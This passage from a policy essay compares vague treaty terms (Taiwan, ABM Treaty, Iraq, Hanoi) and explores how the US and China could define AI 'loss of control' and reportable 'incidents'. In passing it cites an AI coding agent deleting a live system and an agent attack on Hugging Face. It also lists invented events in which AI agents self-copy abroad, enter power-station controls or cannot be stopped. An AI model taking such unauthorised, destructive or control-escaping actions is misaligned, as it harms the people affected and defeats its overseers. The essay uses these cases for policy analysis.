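In all four cases, at least one party could act alone, so the risk of doing so matters more in explaining how the cases differ. China could try to take Taiwan by force, but it would risk war with the United States, so it has had a strong reason not to contest the ambiguous word. The United States had far less to fear from Iraq in 2003.

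A procedure is not enough either. The climate parties needed 18 years to agree on a number, and the Taiwan formula has lasted longer than that with no procedure. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had a standing commission for questions of interpretation, but its meaning was still bitterly disputed. Procedures seem more useful for giving a term a meaning than for stopping a government that has lost patience. In the Israeli-Jordanian crisis, a joint committee already existed, but the Israeli commissioner had to visit Jordan to calm things down.

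A deadline lets the less patient side choose when to have the argument. Iraq's declaration was due within a month, so American lawyers could announce a violation long before the inspectors finished. The 1972 communiqué set no date by which anyone had to show what "acknowledges" required.

The explanation that best fits the outcomes is whether both sides could tolerate inaction. That depended partly on how much else in the agreement relied on the disputed word. China and the United States exchanged ambassadors and withdrew forces under separate, precise promises, so they kept those gains despite disagreeing about Taiwan's status. In Hanoi, the meaning of "denuclearization" determined how much each side owed the other, so they could not make the exchange without settling it. But governments that can tolerate inaction are under no pressure to define their terms and may never do so, as happened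 with the AI thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

### How much four cases can prove

This comparison can suggest what to look for, but it cannot show that these conditions caused the outcomes. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases are also famous ones, picked because they ended differently. Historians record little about vague clauses that officials quietly clarified, or about negotiations that failed because somebody refused to accept a vague clause.

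The most promising condition, that both sides can tolerate inaction, looks stronger in hindsight than it is. Both sides appear able to tolerate inaction over Taiwan because they have done so. In 1996, when Chinese missiles were landing near the island, a careful observer might have concluded that they could not. A fair test would judge each side's patience from what it had said and done before the outcome was known.

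People can also disagree about which cases succeeded. Byers counts Resolution 1441 as a partial success because the rules on war survived, while someone who wanted the Council to prevent the invasion would count it as a failure. Judgments of the climate convention also depend on the goal, since it succeeded in defining danger but has done much less well at avoiding it.

Finally, each outcome has other plausible causes. North Korea may never have intended to give up its weapons under any wording, and its violation of the much clearer 1992 declaration supports that view. A fairer test would compare vague and precise clauses on the same subject, as Linos and Pegram did. That is hard to do for security agreements, because governments rarely let four people draft them in a hurry, as happened with the text Linos and Pegram studied.

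## How a vague term can be given a meaning after signature

The parties to the climate convention took 18 years to attach a temperature to the word "dangerous". After signing, governments can also define a term through treaty law, a joint commission, a glossary, an expert body or a list of examples. All of these methods work best when neither side has much to lose from how the term is defined.

### What treaty law allows

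Suppose two states sign a treaty that requires them to report any "serious loss of control" of an AI system, and one later accuses the other of hiding an incident. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they must interpret the words in good faith, by their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A term can also carry a "special meaning" if the parties intended one, according to the text quoted by Aceris Law. If the meaning is still ambiguous, they can consult the negotiating records under Article 32. This may not help with constructive ambiguity, because the records will mostly show that the negotiators failed to agree.

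Article 31 also gives weight to what the parties do after signing. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) sets out the rules. The parties can agree on an interpretation later, and this agreement need not be legally binding. Two ministries could therefore agree in a joint note that "serious" includes any incident that closes a hospital, without going back to their parliaments.

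Practice can settle a meaning too, if it shows that the parties agree. If both states spent five years reporting every unauthorised entry into foreign computers, a tribunal might conclude that they considered such entries serious. Silence can also count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. But a merely practical arrangement does not count as a position on what the treaty means. A cautious government could therefore state in each report that it was reporting as a courtesy and accepted no duty to do so.

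Under Article 33, each official language version of a treaty has equal authority unless the parties choose one to prevail, and an interpreter presumes that a term means the same in all of them. If a difference remains, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose. For example, the Chinese term 失控 can also cover terrorists' access to weapons knowledge, which "loss of control" normally would not. The narrower meaning, in which the AI system itself escapes control, fits both texts best. A tribunal that thought the treaty was meant to prevent every kind of AI catastrophe might still choose the wider one.

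The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. However, the General Assembly's text describes Articles 31 and 32 as customary international law, which also applies to states that are not parties to the convention.

The rules help much less with political declarations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", which excludes the Bletchley Declaration and the other summit texts. Their signatories could borrow the same methods, but a government that rejected the result would break no law. Article 33 is even harder to apply to the US and Chinese statements of September 2026, because each government published its own text and there are no agreed versions to reconcile. The two governments could still define "incident" in a later joint statement, though only political pressure would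 make them follow it.

### How a private commission defined a missile test

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. To prevent either country from turning ordinary air defences into missile defences, it banned testing other equipment "in an ABM mode", but it did not define that phrase. The American delegation had suggested its own meaning in April 1972, in a unilateral statement reproduced in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Under that meaning, the phrase would cover, for example, testing a missile against a target that flew like a strategic missile, or at an altitude too high for shooting down aircraft.

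The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from the two countries discussed such questions in private. In November 1978 they agreed on a definition in the commission's *Agreed Statement*. A radar counted as tested in an ABM mode if it had tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, even if the interceptor missed. It did not count if a missile had merely crossed its field of view while the radar was doing another job. The definition excluded early-warning radars, and the officials promised to discuss any doubtful radar in the commission. The definition left out the altitude test that the United States had wanted.

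The two countries also promised not to test air defences and missile defences at the same range at the same time. This left open whether they could *operate* an air-defence radar there during a missile test, perhaps to protect the range from aircraft. They closed most of that gap in June 1985, in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985). Both agreed not to launch strategic missiles towards a test range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air defences there were operating. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft forced one of them to break this rule, that country would explain the circumstances within 30 days. Relations were poor, but officials could still settle a narrow technical question that neither government had much reason to fight over.

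### The dispute over "other physical principles"

Four months later, the United States announced a new reading of the treaty that threatened to remove one of its main limits. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was exploring defences against missiles, including lasers in space. Article V of the treaty banned the development and testing of space-based ABM systems. The treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, which could mean either of two things:

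- on the narrow reading, these were examples from 1972, and Article V also banned tests of space-based lasers;
- on the broad reading, Article V covered only those three kinds of equipment, and the countries could test lasers in space.

Supporters of the broad reading relied on Agreed Statement D, which the two delegations had initialled along with the treaty. It said that if systems "based on other physical principles" later appeared, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" and agreement. On the broad reading, the countries could develop and test such systems until they had agreed on limits.

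Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, presented the broad reading on television on 6 October 1985. The next day, Nitze pointed out in a memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that the government had until then told Congress and its allies that Article V applied to such systems too. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that the new reading "came to light" while officials were exploring the limits on SDI research. A paper in the CIA's files, also called *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, argued that the broad reading was legally correct and "vital to deploying SDI". Officials looking for permission to test therefore had a strong reason to find the broad reading, though this doesn't prove it wrong.

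The American *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) lists questions for a session of the joint commission opening on 9 October, among them how quickly ABM launchers could be reloaded. But Reagan settled the American position at home, in a White House directive of 11 October, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). His government then said that it considered the broad reading justified but would keep SDI within the narrow one for the time being. In the British House of Lords, Lord Kennet asked whether the treaty's meaning was a matter for the joint commission or for the "choice" of the American president. According to UK Parliament records, the British government replied that it was for the parties to resolve.

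A commission that needed the consent of both sides could not resolve the question while Reagan's most ambitious defence programme depended on the answer. American officials also disagreed among themselves. One called it the "most difficult and controversial" question in the talks on space and defence, in a memorandum that the U.S. State Department later published. PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, blames missile defence for the failure of the Geneva and Reykjavik summits to produce agreements. The United States formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, under a new president with different plans for missile defence.

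The commission also struggled with complaints about conduct. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan said that extensive exchanges in the commission and elsewhere had not persuaded the Soviet Union to correct its violations. A similar US–China commission could probably decide whether a one-hour outage is "serious", but it would have much more trouble deciding whether "loss of control" covers a military AI project that one government badly wants.

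### Glossaries for nuclear weapons and AI

A glossary lets governments compare what they mean by a term before an incident makes the comparison urgent. The American National Academies and a group of Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, published in 2008. The National Academies say it led to an official version. The five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, known as the P5, set up a working group on a glossary in 2011. China coordinated the work from 2012 to 2015, according to the P5 glossary's foreword (2022). The P5 presented the first edition in 2015 and a second followed in 2022.

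They needed four years for the first edition, even though they had negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades. An agreed definition also doesn't oblige anyone to act. North Korea and the United States could have signed the same definition of "denuclearization" and still disagreed about who had to act first.

The closest equivalent for AI is an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have convened since 2019. According to a Brookings transcript (2025), participants found early on that they could not understand each other precisely without shared definitions. Each side wrote its own glossary rather than negotiating a joint one. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that, at a meeting in Munich in February 2025,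 the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine.

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024, since extended) defines loss of control as a context in which people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Chinese entry, by the legal scholar Li Qiang in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. Li proposes that it occurs when the system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

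The first alternative makes the Chinese definition broader. When Amazon's coding agent deleted a live system to fix a bug, it did not do what people intended, so Li's definition would probably cover the outage. The American definition probably would not, because engineers could still direct the agent. Li's definition also includes access to weapons knowledge, so an American official who had read both entries would know to ask what a Chinese warning about 失控 referred to.

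Li suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises or plans its actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. By analogy, a company that gave an AI agent a general task and supervised its work might have overall control of the agent. If the agent then broke into a bank on its own initiative, the company would lack effective control of the break-in. The two governments could use this distinction to describe an incident more exactly, though they would still have to decide which kind of control matters for reporting.

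The glossaries can also show differences within one country. The American experts define a catastrophic risk as a risk of permanently harming at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or of making at least half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For the United States, 20 per cent is about 68 million people, more than a million times California's threshold of 50 people. The same glossary defines "meaningful human control", a phrase the American government avoided in the talks on autonomous weapons.

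This is one reason not to treat the entries as government policy. Brookings says that none of its definitions is official and that official policy will supersede them. The American glossary also has no entry for "incident", the word that most needs defining for the new US–China channel.

### Definitions from expert bodies

Governments could avoid negotiating a definition by adopting one that experts have already written. An obvious source is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by governments that have not accepted its terms as law. No government appears to have adopted its definition of loss of control. The European Union's code and the Senate bill use their own definitions, and California's law leaves the term undefined.

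Chinese experts have used the report's findings more readily than its terms. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua cites the report's warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But Li's glossary entry relies on Chinese documents and international law and does not mention the report. Governments may also accept an expert's account of a danger more easily than a definition that could later be used against them.

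The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and their reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Developing countries might find the panel's definitions easier to accept because the whole UN membership had a part in creating the panel. No government is yet known to have adopted a definition from it.

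If governments borrowed an expert definition, they would need to specify the edition. The Safety Report changed its test for loss of control between 2025 and 2026, so a treaty that referred to the latest edition would have changed meaning without any government voting on it. If the treaty gave no instructions, governments could not assume that a rival's silence meant it had accepted the experts' wording. The General Assembly's text rules out that presumption even for expert bodies that a treaty creates.

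### A list of agreed examples

The 1978 definition of "tested in an ABM mode" consisted largely of examples of what counted and what did not. The United States and China could define an AI "incident" the same way without first agreeing on what "serious" or "loss of control" means. Experts quoted by VOA thought an initial exchange of information about recent incidents would be a sign of progress. Officials could go through those incidents and ask each other which ones they would have wanted to hear about.

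The following list is an invented illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

| Event | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI agent closes a hospital in the other country against its operator's wishes | Report | The other country will notice and may suspect an attack |
| 2. An AI system copies itself onto computers in the other country, and its developer cannot stop the copies | Report | The developer needs help from abroad |
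| 3. An AI agent enters the controls of a power station in the other country without permission but changes nothing | Report | The entry could look like preparation for sabotage |
| 4. An AI agent in a test reads non-public pages of the other country's government website | Disputed | The country where the test took place may call it minor; the other will want to know what the agent read |
| 5. A developer cannot stop a model for two days, but the model never leaves the developer's data centre | Disputed | One government wants early warning; the other considers the event a domestic secret |

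Both governments would probably report the first three events because silence could harm them more than a warning would. Event 3 is the least certain to be reported, since a government whose spies had entered the same power station might not want anyone to examine the station's network.

A consultation rule for the disputed events might read:

*Either side may ask about an event that resembles event 4 or 5, or that the list does not mention. The other side will reply within 72 hours and say whether the event is still causing harm. If the two sides disagree about whether it required a report, their technical officials will meet within 30 days. A reply does not concede a duty to report. If the officials agree, they will add the event to the list.*

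The rule that a reply concedes nothing should make it easier to answer. But it helps only if the other government already suspects something. Event 5 leaves no trace abroad, so that government would probably never know to ask about it.

A list can also create new arguments about what it omits. If it mentions a hospital but not a bank, a lawyer could argue that the parties meant to exclude banks. The American statement of 1972 avoided this by introducing its events with "for example". The illustrative rule allows questions about unlisted events for the same reason, though it does not require a government to report them.

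Even an incomplete list could delay the first dispute, because fewer incidents would fall between the two governments' readings.

### Whether an early definition would last

A precise definition can become a bad one when the technology changes. If governments had written an incident list in early 2023, they might have focused on chatbots that gave dangerous advice and left out hundreds of agents coordinating a break-in. A company could then have followed the list without reporting the attack on Hugging Face. The list might even have made officials less alert to other dangers.

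The ABM Treaty had this problem more than once. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the treaty drew no precise line between the defences it limited and the shorter-range missile defences it allowed. The line mattered more as the allowed defences improved. The United States wanted to be sure it could build these defences, while Russia feared that they might also stop its long-range missiles. In 1997 the two countries signed statements that used speeds and ranges to separate the two kinds of defence, but the statements never entered into force.

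Review dates are the usual answer to this objection. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, but a review does not guarantee that anyone will update the definitions. For the third review, in 1988, *National Security Decision Directive 313* told American delegates to press the Soviet Union to dismantle two radars and to resolve other complaints about compliance. Five years would also be far too long for AI. The parties could review an incident list every year and allow either side to call an earlier meeting after an event the list did not cover.

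The governments would also have to decide what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the old list expired, either government could end the reporting duty by refusing to renew it. If it stayed in force, a government that benefited from an outdated definition could block any change. For incident reports, keeping the old list is probably better, because it would still produce warnings about the events it covered.
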